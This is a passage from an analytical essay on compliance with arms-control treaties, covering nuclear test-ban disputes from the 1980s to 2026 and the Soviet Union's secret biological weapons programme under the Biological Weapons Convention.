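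A test of exactly 150 kilotons therefore produces a magnitude of about 5.7 in Nevada and 6.1 in Kazakhstan. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to the Kazakh test would calculate a yield of about 470 kilotons, three times the limit. American analysts knew they had to correct for this difference but disagreed about how much. A correction of 0.2, about half the real difference, would still have put the yield of a legal test at about 260 kilotons.

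In January 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the 150-kiloton limit, and repeated the charge in later years. Several academic seismologists had been arguing since the early 1980s that the correction was too small. In 1986 the CIA changed its method, reportedly lowering its estimates of Soviet yields by about a fifth. Two years later Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the Soviet Union was observing a yield limit, and that the pattern of estimates was consistent with 150 kilotons. It also noted that the estimates had random errors. If an estimate can be wrong by a factor of two, a 150-kiloton test may be estimated at anywhere from 75 to 300 kilotons, and about half the tests held exactly at the limit will appear to break it.

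The two governments then measured each other's explosions at close range. In August 1988 Soviet scientists recorded an American test in Nevada, and in September Americans recorded a Soviet one near Semipalatinsk. Each team put a cable in the ground near the bomb and timed how fast the shock wave crushed it. The yields they obtained supported the larger correction, which removes most of the evidence for deliberate cheating. Some Soviet tests may still have gone over the limit, but the two governments had agreed in 1974 to tolerate one or two slight, unintended breaches a year.

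Neither side had used the treaty's own remedy, which was for each to describe the rock at its test sites and give the true yields of two past tests from each distinct area, so that the other could calibrate its formula. This exchange was due only on ratification, which the US Senate did not approve until September 1990, partly because of the alleged violations. The treaty entered into force that December, seven weeks after the last Soviet test.

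### Gorbachev's moratorium

At the end of July 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev, who had led the Soviet Union since March, announced that it would stop all nuclear explosions on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of Hiroshima. He invited the United States to join. President Ronald Reagan refused, saying that the United States had to test for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons, and invited Soviet experts to measure a test in Nevada instead. His officials called the offer propaganda. Gorbachev extended the halt anyway:

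| Date | What the Soviet Union undertook |
|---|---|
| July 1985 | No tests from 6 August to the end of the year, or longer if the United States joined |
| January 1986 | No tests until 31 March |
| March 1986 | No tests after 31 March until the next American one |
| April 1986 | Released from its promise by an American test on 10 April |
| May 1986, after the Chernobyl accident | No tests until 6 August |
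| August 1986 | No tests until 1 January 1987 |
| December 1986 | To resume after the first American test of 1987 |

The United States tested on 3 February 1987 and the Soviet Union on 26 February. The Soviet moratorium had lasted almost nineteen months, and the United States had exploded about 25 devices in that time.

In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations around the Semipalatinsk test site. American seismologists began running the first one in July at Karkaralinsk, about 200 kilometres from the site, and two more followed. American diplomats had sought to place instruments near a Soviet test site since 1958, but a private group achieved it. The stations could not guard against secret tests, because the Soviet government could send the Americans away whenever it liked, and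 once testing resumed it made them switch off the instruments during tests. But the stations recorded how clearly seismic waves travelled through Kazakh rock, which was directly relevant to the argument about yields.

Whether the United States exploited the moratorium depends on what it would have done otherwise. It had not agreed to stop testing, so it broke no commitment by continuing. It also did not speed up, conducting 18 tests in 1984, 17 in 1985 and 14 in 1986. The Soviet Union had conducted 27 tests in 1984, and at that rate it gave up about 40 during the moratorium. It did not make up for them later, conducting 23 tests in 1987, 16 in 1988 and seven in 1989.

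It is harder to judge what the Americans learned from their 25 tests, because much of it is secret. One test, in December 1985, was an experiment for an X-ray laser that would use a nuclear explosion to destroy missiles in flight. The Soviets feared that project, but it never produced a weapon. The Americans also maintained and modernised warheads, as they would have done in any case. No public evidence suggests that the Soviet pause changed the balance between the two countries. Unilateral restraint did little harm to the Soviet position when both sides had large stockpiles and hundreds of tests behind them.

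Gorbachev did not get the mutual halt he wanted. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop American tests above one kiloton for a year if the Soviet Union did the same, but it dropped the demand in October, before Reagan and Gorbachev met in Iceland. The seismic stations outlasted the Soviet moratorium, and together with the joint measurements of 1988 they made later limits easier to check.

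### A halt in several pieces

The next halt came about piecemeal, with governments stopping at different times and for different reasons.

| | Last test |
|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 24 October 1990 |
| Britain | 26 November 1991 |
| United States | 23 September 1992 |
| France | 27 January 1996 |
| China | 29 July 1996 |
| India | 13 May 1998 |
| Pakistan | 30 May 1998 |
| North Korea | 3 September 2017 |

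In its last test, the Soviet Union exploded eight charges together at Novaya Zemlya in the Arctic, with a combined yield of 70 kilotons, according to Panamericana's *Rusia lanza advertencia sobre el reinicio de pruebas nucleares*. Protests in Kazakhstan had by then made the Semipalatinsk test site hard to use, and Gorbachev declared a one-year moratorium in October 1991. France suspended its tests in April 1992. That autumn the US Congress imposed a nine-month halt over President George H. W. Bush's objections, and Britain, which tested in Nevada, had to stop as well.

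In July 1993 President Bill Clinton extended the American testing moratorium on condition that no other country tested. China tested in October. Clinton ordered preparations for a possible resumption but kept the moratorium through six more Chinese tests. France resumed testing in 1995 under a new president, Jacques Chirac, who wanted to certify a warhead and collect data for computer simulation. He announced up to eight tests, carried out six amid worldwide protest, and then closed the site. Russia, Britain and the United States did not test in response to either country. In the simple repeated game, a party that sees its rival defect returns to racing. But the United States had conducted over a thousand tests and China fewer than fifty, so a few more Chinese explosions posed little danger, and the Americans wanted a treaty.

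The UN General Assembly endorsed that treaty, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), by 158 votes to 3 on 10 September 1996. Two weeks later Clinton signed it with the pen that Kennedy had used in 1963, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* recounts. The treaty bans all nuclear explosions and drops the yearly inspection quotas of 1963. Any member may request an inspection, which goes ahead if 30 of the 51 states on an executive council approve.

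That procedure has never operated because the treaty is not in force. It first needs ratification by all 44 countries it names, which have nuclear weapons or the potential to build them. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, with 48 votes in favor and 51 against, when approval needed two-thirds. According to Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*, a Russian explainer on the treaty, 35 of the 44 have ratified. The United States, China, Egypt, Israel and Iran have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia has withdrawn its ratification.

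India tested five nuclear devices in May 1998, and Pakistan responded with its own tests within three weeks. Both then declared moratoria. North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. All three countries broke a widely shared norm, but none had signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, so their tests are not evidence that signatories cheat. The treaty's monitoring network, which operates even though the treaty is not in force, detected all six North Korean tests.

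### Russia's withdrawal and Trump's order

In November 2023 Russia revoked its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. It remains a signatory and said it would not test unless the United States did. The Russian foreign ministry, quoted in Interfax's *МИД отметил, что РФ продолжает соблюдать свой добровольный мораторий на ядерные испытания*, describes the revocation as restoring a legal balance with Washington. It adds that Russia finished its part of the monitoring network, 32 stations in all, in December 2023.

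On 29 October 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the Department of War to begin nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) points out that the Department of Energy tests nuclear weapons, and that Trump's vice president and defense secretary did not make the order any clearer. It could have meant nuclear explosions or missile flights. A few days later, the energy secretary said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. On 5 November, Vladimir Putin said that Russia had no plans to abandon its obligations but would respond if the United States or another signatory held a full-scale test.

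Specialists interviewed in *Experts* (Losey 2025) expected that if the United States resumed testing, other countries would follow and have a chance to catch up in nuclear knowledge. On this view, the halt favors the United States because it preserves a lead of about a thousand tests over China and about 300 over Russia. The argument holds only if China and Russia are really observing the halt.

### The charge against China

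On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that they were not. In the text of his speech, DiNanno (2026), *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, he explains that "an equal basis" referred to Russian and Chinese tests. He repeated an earlier American assessment that Russia had conducted supercritical tests, those with a self-sustaining chain reaction. He also made a new charge that China had secretly exploded a nuclear device on 22 June 2020 and was preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. He said China had used decoupling, Latter's method of muffling an explosion in a large cavity.

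*U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) describes this as the first direct American accusation that China had violated its CTBT obligations. In 2019 the State Department raised concerns about Chinese activities but did not conclude that there was a breach. Both accused governments rejected the charges as groundless. Beijing called them a pretext for new American tests and asked Washington to renew its commitment to the moratorium.

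Robert Floyd, head of the CTBTO, the treaty's monitoring organization, answered the same day. His *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026) says that the network had recorded no event with the characteristics of a nuclear test, and that it can reliably detect explosions of about 500 tonnes or more. On 17 February an American official, Christopher Yeaw, put the event at 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time, with a magnitude of 2.75. OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that he would not say how large the explosion was. Floyd (2026) then disclosed that the network had recorded two very small tremors at that time, 12 seconds apart, and said that their cause could not be determined with confidence from its data alone. The locations he gave are about 60 kilometres apart, but signals this weak give only a rough location.

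Others looked and came away unsure:

- NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological foundation, found that the signal had strong compressional waves compared with its shear waves, as an explosion would. It warned that an earthquake can look the same when only one good station records it, and said it could neither confirm nor refute the charge.
- CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found nothing conclusive in pictures of the test site.
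- Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, considers three possibilities: an explosion too small for the network, one that its analysts missed, or none at all.
- No other government had confirmed the charge by 17 February, according to PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), a Polish institute's analysis.

The American figures are consistent with one another. If the formula for Kazakhstan also holds for the hard rock at Lop Nur, a magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to about five tonnes of explosive in close contact with the rock. Liang cites a 2012 US National Academies report that found a cavity in hard rock would reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. The true yield would then have been between 100 and 200 tonnes. This is a rough estimate, because the formula comes from far larger explosions. It also assumes a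 nuclear explosion, though a small earthquake or five tonnes of ordinary explosive could produce the same magnitude.

Some of the dispute may be about definitions. NPR's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (2026) quotes the arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis noting that the CTBT doesn't define an explosion and that China and Russia may think it permits very small chain reactions. The CTBTO (2019) published a statement by a group of eminent advisers saying that all signatories share a "zero-yield" understanding. Under that standard, even the tiny American hydronuclear experiments of 1960 and 1961 would be violations today.

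If China did test, it could have gained something. The National Academies judged that explosions under 100 tons help with safety and with simple low-yield weapons, while those between 100 tons and a kiloton can help improve a warhead's design. China has more to learn from such tests than the United States, which has far more data from full-scale ones. DiNanno quoted the strategist Fred Iklé, who wrote in 1961 that whether a violator gains depends on the consequences of the violation. But DiNanno did not say what China had learned, and he made the charge more than five and a half years after the alleged test. The earlier dispute over the 150-kiloton limit is a reason for caution about an accusation that rests on a disputed seismic reading, but it is not evidence that this one is false.

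An inspection might once have settled the matter, since a nuclear explosion leaves radioactive traces underground. But the CTBT allows inspections only after it enters into force, and both the accuser and the accused are among the states preventing that. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the American nuclear weapons agency, suggested that the United States, Russia and China could instead bring radiation detectors to one another's subcritical experiments, which use nuclear material but stop short of a chain reaction. *The CTBT at 30* (2026), a speech by the head of the Arms Control Association, an American group that campaigns for the treaty, supports the idea.

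According to the same speech, given in September 2026, the Trump administration had taken no active steps that year to resume explosive testing but was probably still considering it. At the end of August, the UN's disarmament chief warned that any new test could provoke others (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states’ refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that American officials have been raising their suspicions about nuclear tests with China in confidential talks. On 30 September, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2026) set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to learn how to recognise a decoupled nuclear test.

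## The Biological Weapons Convention and the secret Soviet programme

The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans weapons that spread disease or natural poisons. In the same years, it began building the largest biological weapons programme in history. Russia's first president admitted the breach in 1992.

### The American renunciation

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its work to defence. The existing programme was large and operational. *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999) reports that the American military had accepted seven agents for use and that a plant in Arkansas could produce 650 tons a month. The United States destroyed the stocks in 1971 and 1972 in front of American and foreign reporters, and turned some of the laboratories over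 to cancer research. Nixon acted unilaterally, without making any of this depend on what other countries did.

The White House had ordered a review of policy on 28 May 1969, according to the Meselson Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969*. Nixon's reasons were partly military and partly political. He could already threaten an attacker with nuclear weapons, and germs act slowly and drift with the wind. His speechwriter William Safire remembered him saying, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em." *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* places the decision amid growing protest at home and abroad over the American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Giving up biological weapons answered some of that criticism without affecting the war, since nobody was using them there.

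*Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, suggests another motive for Nixon's announcement. Secret field trials had shown that biological weapons could kill on a huge scale, and American planners feared that poor countries would acquire them as a cheap answer to the atomic bomb. On this account, Nixon meant the announcement to persuade others that the weapons were not worth having, which the Americans knew to be misleading.

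If that is right, the United States gave up weapons that worked, but if they were as unreliable as Nixon's announcement implied, it gave up very little. Any estimate of what the Soviet Union gained by keeping its own also depends on how well such weapons worked.

### What the Convention bans

Before 1969, diplomats had always negotiated over biological and chemical weapons together. Britain, which had also given up its biological weapons, proposed covering them in a separate treaty. The Soviet Union opposed this at first but changed its position in 1971, then settled the final text with the United States. Governments signed the Convention on 10 April 1972, and it entered into force on 26 March 1975. It now has 189 members, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes biologiques* (2026).

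Members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins in types or amounts that peaceful purposes can't justify. They also give up weapons and equipment designed to deliver such agents. Whether keeping an agent is legal depends on its purpose, so a laboratory may keep a deadly bacterium to develop a vaccine but not to fill bombs. Other defensive work, such as making protective equipment and detectors, is also legal. The Convention doesn't mention research. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, written testimony to the US Congress, notes that the British draft would have banned research for weapons and that the American and Soviet negotiators dropped this ban.

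The Convention provides for no inspections. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto and Russia still has one. Leitenberg says the two superpowers deleted on-site verification from the British draft, but Jonathan Tucker and Erin Mahan disagree in a National Defense University study of Nixon's decision. Britain had argued in 1968 that nobody could verify a biological ban in the usual sense, and its draft relied on investigating complaints, above all complaints that someone had used the weapons.

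Neither superpower pressed for stronger verification. Moscow generally refused to accept foreign inspectors under arms control agreements. The Nixon administration had already given up biological weapons, so a weak treaty required nothing more of it, and it did not think a cheater would gain much. The Convention's members tried to add verification in the 1990s by negotiating a protocol with declarations and visits, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that the visits would not catch cheaters and would put military and commercial secrets at risk.

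### A ministry, a front company and an academy

According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia Biological Overview*, the Soviet programme dated from 1928, when the military official Yakov Fishman recommended it after tests on animals. By the late 1960s it had stagnated, which Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, attributes to two causes. Most senior officers had come to think that nuclear weapons made biological ones unnecessary, and Soviet biology was backward because Stalin and Khrushchev had let the agronomist Trofim Lysenko suppress genetics until 1964. Igor Domaradskij, a scientist in the programme, later claimed that the military had considered closing it.

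The Soviet leadership decided to expand its biological weapons programme instead. Leitenberg dates the Central Committee's approval to the end of 1971, about four months before the Soviet Union signed the Convention. Zilinskas places the decision between 1969 and 1971, and says that a top-secret edict of 1971 ordered the creation of Biopreparat, the programme's civilian front. Davis says the Politburo formed and funded Biopreparat in 1973 and 1974. These dates may describe different stages of one process, but the records that would show this remain secret. On any of these dates, the Soviet Union was planning the expansion before it signed the Convention and carried out most of it afterwards.

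| Part of the programme | What it did |
|---|---|
| Ministry of Defence, 15th Directorate | Directed the programme and ran closed military institutes at Kirov, Sverdlovsk and Zagorsk |
| Biopreparat | Researched, developed and produced weapons under cover of a civilian industry |
| Ministries of Health and Agriculture | Ran further sites, some of them working on diseases of crops and livestock |
| Academy of Sciences | Supplied expertise, with five of its institutes taking part |
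| Military-Industrial Commission | Kept the programme supplied and politically protected |

The Soviet Union had a large legitimate industry that used microbes to make drugs and food supplements, and Biopreparat passed for part of it. A general ran Biopreparat, which reported to the 15th Directorate. According to Davis, civilian work never accounted for much more than 15 percent of activity at any Biopreparat site.

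Estimates of the programme's size vary with what each author counts. Davis counts 52 Biopreparat sites, some of them only workshops, garages or decoys, and at least 50,000 employees at its height, with another 15,000 in the defence ministry's own facilities. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities across the whole programme. A review in Strategic Studies Quarterly of *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the 2012 history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, puts the total staff at 65,000. This is the sum of Davis's two figures, so it may not be independent confirmation. Most of these people were support staff. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that between 1,000 and 2,000 Biopreparat scientists were experts on deadly pathogens.

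The programme kept at least seven or eight plants ready to produce thousands of tons of agent within a year if leaders expected a major war with the United States, so it did not depend on large stockpiles. This was a form of hedging, but the preparations themselves violated the Convention.

Much of the new research used genetic engineering, which American biologists had developed in the early 1970s as a way to move genes between organisms. The military wanted organisms that would survive better outside the laboratory and be harder to detect or treat. A second decree, in 1974, promoted the same techniques in medicine, agriculture and industry, which gave Soviet biologists a civilian reason to study them. In February 1975, a month before the Convention entered into force, several Soviet biologists attended the international meeting at Asilomar, California, on how to make such experiments safe.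 They may have known little or nothing about the weapons work, because the programme was more secret than the nuclear one and required a special clearance.

### From an outbreak to an admission

In April 1979 people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals, began dying of anthrax. Spores had escaped from a production building inside a military compound. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while American intelligence suspected an accident at a weapons plant, and in 1980 the United States asked the Soviet Union for an explanation. The meat story lasted for more than a decade. Anthrax occurs naturally in livestock, and some respected Western scientists found the story plausible, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had argued against the American biological weapons programme in the 1960s.

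Meselson could not investigate on site until 1992. He and his colleagues identified at least 66 people who had died and worked out where they had been during the day in early April. They reported in Science in 1994 that most of the victims had been within a narrow strip running south from the military compound to the edge of the city. Livestock had died in six villages further along the same line, and weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April. Bad meat could not have produced this pattern. Two local pathologists had also kept tissue samples hidden from the secret police in 1979, and these showed that victims had inhaled the spores.

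The study was convincing partly because its evidence was simple, a map and a wind direction. But governments did not have the map in 1979, and the Soviet government would not let anyone make one. After the accident, the Soviet Union moved production from Sverdlovsk to a site in Kazakhstan.

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, exposed the programme when he defected to Britain in 1989. (Leitenberg gives the month as October, Zilinskas as March.) Davis, then a British intelligence officer, helped question him. Pasechnik described an effort ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated. *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (Cross and Carus, 2025) cites a former head of the US National Intelligence Council who called misjudging this programme the most significant American intelligence failure of the Cold War.

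In March 1990 the American and British governments privately asked Moscow to end the programme. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 on which President George H. W. Bush, Margaret Thatcher or senior officials raised it again. Each time, Mikhail Gorbachev denied that it existed. Politburo papers show that he knew about it, though his military was also lying to him about it. The Politburo had discussed the programme since 1986, and had considered destroying the stocks while keeping the rest of the programme. In January 1991 a joint British and American team secretly made the first visit to Biopreparat sites.

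Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme. He had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the outbreak, and in May 1992 he said publicly that the military had caused it. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy director of Biopreparat now known as Ken Alibek, arrived in the United States the same year and gave a fuller account.

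| Event | Time since the Convention entered into force |
|---|---|
| Sverdlovsk outbreak gives strong grounds for suspicion | 4 years |
| Pasechnik's information convinces British and American officials | 14½ years |
| Yeltsin's admission | Nearly 17 years |

In the worked example of a repeated game, if each period is a year, a country gains by cheating if it can keep the cheating hidden for seven years. The Soviet Union had twice that long. Discovery also brought almost no penalty. The Americans and British did not resume their own programmes or, at first, even make the matter public, probably because they had much else to settle with Gorbachev and did not want to weaken him.

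In September 1992 Russia signed a statement with the United States and Britain that promised access to the military institutes. Over the next two years Western teams visited non-military sites in Russia, and Russian teams visited American and British ones, including some owned by drug companies. But Russia would not open the military institutes, and its negotiators dragged out the talks until they ended in 1996. Yeltsin had promised to dismiss the officers who ran the programme, but he left them in place. American and European aid secured more access than the talks did. It funded the conversion of Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites to civilian work and gave outsiders regular access to them. The three main military institutes stayed closed, and under Vladimir Putin the Russian government returned to saying that the Soviet Union had only done defensive research.

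### Why Moscow broke its promise

The simplest explanation for the expansion is that Soviet leaders saw a chance to get ahead, because the Americans had disarmed and nobody would inspect. Some of the timing fits, because Moscow dropped its objection to a separate biological treaty in the year it approved the expansion. Zilinskas lists good prospects for secrecy among six factors behind the decision, and thinks the General Staff wanted weapons that no enemy knew about or could defend against. He also repeats a remark attributed to Leonid Brezhnev in 1971, that communists had to "string along with the capitalists for a while" while continuing massive military programmes.

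But the Soviet programme was already more than forty years old when Nixon renounced biological weapons. In August 1967, a secret Soviet decree had called for chemical and biological preparations to match the American ones. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, found a reference to the decree in an archive index but couldn't obtain the text. When Leitenberg and Zilinskas asked former weapons scientists whom the weapons were meant for, many answered China. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border in 1969, and China did not join the Convention until 1984. A general who wanted biological weapons for a war with China would have wanted them whether or not the Americans had any.

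The Soviet programme could also only have been opportunistic if Soviet leaders believed that the Americans had stopped, and many of the people running it seem to have thought they had not. Scientists in secret laboratories had to attend briefings at which the KGB, the Soviet security service, told them that the United States was still developing biological weapons. Some found these briefings crude. Military planners had less reason to doubt them, since the same agencies supplied most of what they knew about the United States. The usual theory was that Washington had closed its army laboratories and moved the work to universities and private companies. The Soviet Union was doing the same with Biopreparat. Davis also thinks Moscow could not believe that the Americans would be foolish enough to abandon the weapons.

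Opening former American weapons laboratories to Soviet visitors did not help much. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a delegation around laboratories that were about to become cancer institutes. At a press conference afterwards he complained that the visit had been superficial.

American officials may have fed Soviet suspicion. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army ran an operation to mislead Soviet intelligence about American chemical and biological research. They continued it after Nixon renounced biological weapons, using a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive biological programme. The National Security Council and the CIA did not learn of this until early 1971, and the false messages stopped by the middle of that year.

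How much the deception mattered is uncertain, and leading authorities have described its effect differently. In their 2012 history, as quoted in the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote that it "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax. Two years later Leitenberg told Congress that it had not affected the decision to violate the Convention. Both could be true, because the first statement is about the size of one project and the second is about whether to cheat at all. Leitenberg relied on interviews with former officials and senior scientists, and on the fact that Soviet intelligence never found a secret American site. He adds that the Central Committee papers he obtained never mention the deception, but they date from 1986 to 1992, at least fifteen years later, so the omission is weak evidence. The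 false messages reached Moscow during the months when Soviet officials were preparing their decision.

The third explanation is institutional self-interest, on the part of two men. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a gifted young chemist and one of two scientific advisers to the Politburo, wanted money to help Soviet biology catch up after it had fallen far behind. General Yefim Smirnov ran the existing weapons programme and had to defend it against officers who thought it useless. According to Pasechnik, Ovchinnikov sent the Central Committee a memorandum in 1970 or early 1971 urging it to use the new biology for weapons. Colleagues recalled him saying that nobody would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Zilinskas calls this tactic playing the military card, but allows that the quotation may be invented.

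Brezhnev disliked military questions and left them to the defence ministry. The ministry's intelligence service routinely exaggerated American strength, which helped generals get funding. A claim that the Americans were cheating was therefore useful to the people who made it, and almost nobody had the information to dispute it.

This last explanation accounts for the most, including why a neglected programme suddenly grew and why evidence of American disarmament made so little difference. It also holds whatever Soviet officials believed the Americans were doing, since Smirnov could have pressed his case either way. But the evidence for it comes largely from Biopreparat scientists, who weren't cleared to see top-level decisions. Pasechnik never read Ovchinnikov's memorandum and heard about it from friends. The scientists may also have preferred a story in which ambitious men at the top misled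 everyone else. Self-interest can explain who pushed for the programme, but the Politburo approved it, and the risk was small because the Convention gave Soviet leaders no reason to expect to be caught.

### What the Soviet Union gained

By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested thirteen agents and the means to deliver them. It seems never to have used them in war. Leitenberg found that the military had spray tanks for medium bombers and bombs that scattered bomblets, but that neither could reach any part of the United States except Alaska. He found no evidence for a biological warhead on an intercontinental missile. Davis, however, wrote in 1999 that missiles carrying plague were available before 1985. Leitenberg's conclusion deserves more weight because he drew on many more interviews and on documents unavailable to Davis, although nobody can check it against the closed military archives.

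The stocks that existed in 1990 still held natural strains, not the engineered organisms that had justified the expansion. Cross and Carus add that historians know so little about Soviet plans for using biological weapons that it is reasonable to ask whether the military ever had any such plans. Zilinskas has tried to reconstruct some, in which the military would use the weapons against the survivors of a nuclear war or to stop a much larger Chinese army, but he calls these educated guesses.

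Secrecy also removed any deterrent value, because a country can't deter an enemy with a weapon whose existence it denies. For nearly twenty years Moscow had a capability it could not use to frighten anyone or win a concession. It would have been useful only in a war so bad that Soviet leaders stopped caring about the Convention.

The programme might have been very useful in such a war, since Europe, China and NATO forces around Europe were within range. Zilinskas judges that all NATO countries were poorly prepared for a biological attack. Davis calls the programme extremely cost-effective as a strategic weapon. He estimates that Biopreparat's first fifteen years cost 1.5 billion rubles or more, which was modest compared with the cost of nuclear weapons research. That figure leaves out the military's own institutes, and a low cost does not show that the weapon would have decided a war. The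 Soviet Union already had thousands of nuclear warheads and could have devastated the same targets without it.

*The History of Anthrax Weaponization in the Soviet Union* credits the programme with civilian benefits as well, including wide vaccination against anthrax and the foundations of Russia's largest drug producer. Ovchinnikov did get the money he wanted for biology. But the programme also killed Soviet citizens at Sverdlovsk, and Biopreparat absorbed a generation of scientists whose counterparts in other countries were building the pharmaceutical and biotechnology industries. The Soviet Union would probably have gained more from these scientists if most of their work had not been secret and military.

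### What the United States lost

By keeping its promise, the United States gave up the ability to respond to a biological attack with biological weapons. Nixon had already decided to respond with nuclear weapons instead, and a biological arsenal would not have protected American troops from Soviet germs. Vaccines, detectors and protective clothing would have helped, and the Convention allows all of these.

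Davis describes how the West lost knowledge of biological weapons after 1972, as experts retired or changed jobs, intelligence agencies closed their biological desks, and budgets shrank. In 1979, the year of the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak, a senior British official still called the biological threat nebulous. Davis calls this "nuclear blindness", the belief that only the size of the explosion matters. As a specialist, he has a professional interest in stressing the threat, but the failure to detect Biopreparat supports his account. The treaty required none of this neglect. As with the warships that Congress did not build in the 1920s, the restrained side did less than the agreement allowed, partly because officials had accepted their own government's message that the weapons were of little use.

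If both countries had continued their programmes after 1969, the United States would also have had engineered weapons, and probably better ones, because it led the world in molecular biology. By that comparison, the Soviet Union exploited American restraint, which gave it a monopoly. But Leitenberg notes that nearly every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed something already visible in the American programme before 1969, and that the Pentagon had carelessly published technical details, which the Soviets apparently copied. A continuing American programme would have given the Soviets more ideas and given Smirnov a real threat to cite. American restraint may therefore have slowed the Soviet programme in some respects, even though it left it without a rival.

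As far as anyone can tell, the Soviet Union gained little military advantage from this enormous violation. That was partly luck, because Soviet leaders never fought the kind of war in which they might have used the weapons, and for years nobody in the West knew enough about the programme to prepare for it.

### The other parties

Other countries also had biological weapons programmes after 1972. Cross and Carus estimate that about two dozen countries have had organized programmes since 1900, and that the number with programmes at the same time peaked at ten in the late 1970s, just after the Convention entered into force. Most programmes employed fewer than a hundred people and never had an effective weapon. South Africa, which had joined the Convention in 1975, ran a small covert programme in the 1980s.

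By its own account, Iraq began work on biological weapons in 1974, two years after signing the Convention. By the end of 1990 it had missile warheads and bombs filled with biological agents and ready for use, though it did not use them in the Gulf War. It ratified the Convention only in 1991, after its defeat. UN inspectors then had far more access than any arms control treaty provides, yet Iraq did not admit to an offensive programme until 1995. Davis reports that the inspectors never became confident that Iraq had abandoned the programme.

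The large majority of members, however, have never faced a credible charge of cheating. Cross and Carus attribute this less to the Convention than to the weapons being of little use on the battlefield, and they think governments gladly sign away weapons they don't want. If they are right, the good behaviour of most members is weak evidence that a ban without inspections can hold back a state that wants the weapon. Others give more weight to a widespread revulsion against spreading disease on purpose. Even the cheaters have felt the need to hide what they were doing, which suggests that the ban at least makes states reluctant to possess the weapons openly.

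### Current charges

The U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) contains the latest official American charges. According to Cross and Carus's summary, the United States accuses Russia and North Korea of having offensive programmes and Iran of still intending to research and develop biological agents for offensive purposes. It is less definite about China, saying that Chinese activities raise concerns about compliance. According to The Washington Times (2025), the United States also complains that no one ever verified the end of an older Chinese programme, which the report dates from the early 1950s to at least the late 1980s.

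In April 2026 Dmitri Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, in turn accused the United States and NATO of violating the Convention through more than 300 medical laboratories around the world. La Nouvelle Tribune notes that he offered no documentary evidence. Since 2022 Russia had made a narrower charge about laboratories in Ukraine, which Ukraine denies. In March 2022 the UN said it had no information about any violation, and that November the UN Security Council rejected a Russian proposal for a commission to investigate.

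Moscow revived the charge in June 2026, when Tulsi Gabbard, then about to leave office as US Director of National Intelligence, released documents on American funding for foreign laboratories. A Russian general, Alexei Rtishchev, said the documents proved that Ukraine had breached the convention, according to the Russian news site Lenta.ru. Últimas Noticias' *Demuestran que el Pentágono respaldó el desarrollo de armas biológicas en Ucrania* takes Russia's side, but even it describes the release as dealing with funding in more than 30 countries and weak oversight of work on dangerous viruses. Weak oversight is a reason to worry about accidents, but it does not show that anyone was making weapons. The United States began paying for laboratories in the former Soviet republics after 1991 partly to secure what the Soviet programme had left behind.

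Russian diplomats repeated the charge at the UN General Assembly's 2026 session. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov complained, according to Kommersant, that neither Washington nor Kyiv has answered Moscow's questions. The United States has been asking to visit the three Russian military institutes since 1992.

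## The recombinant DNA pause of 1974–1976 and later pauses in biology

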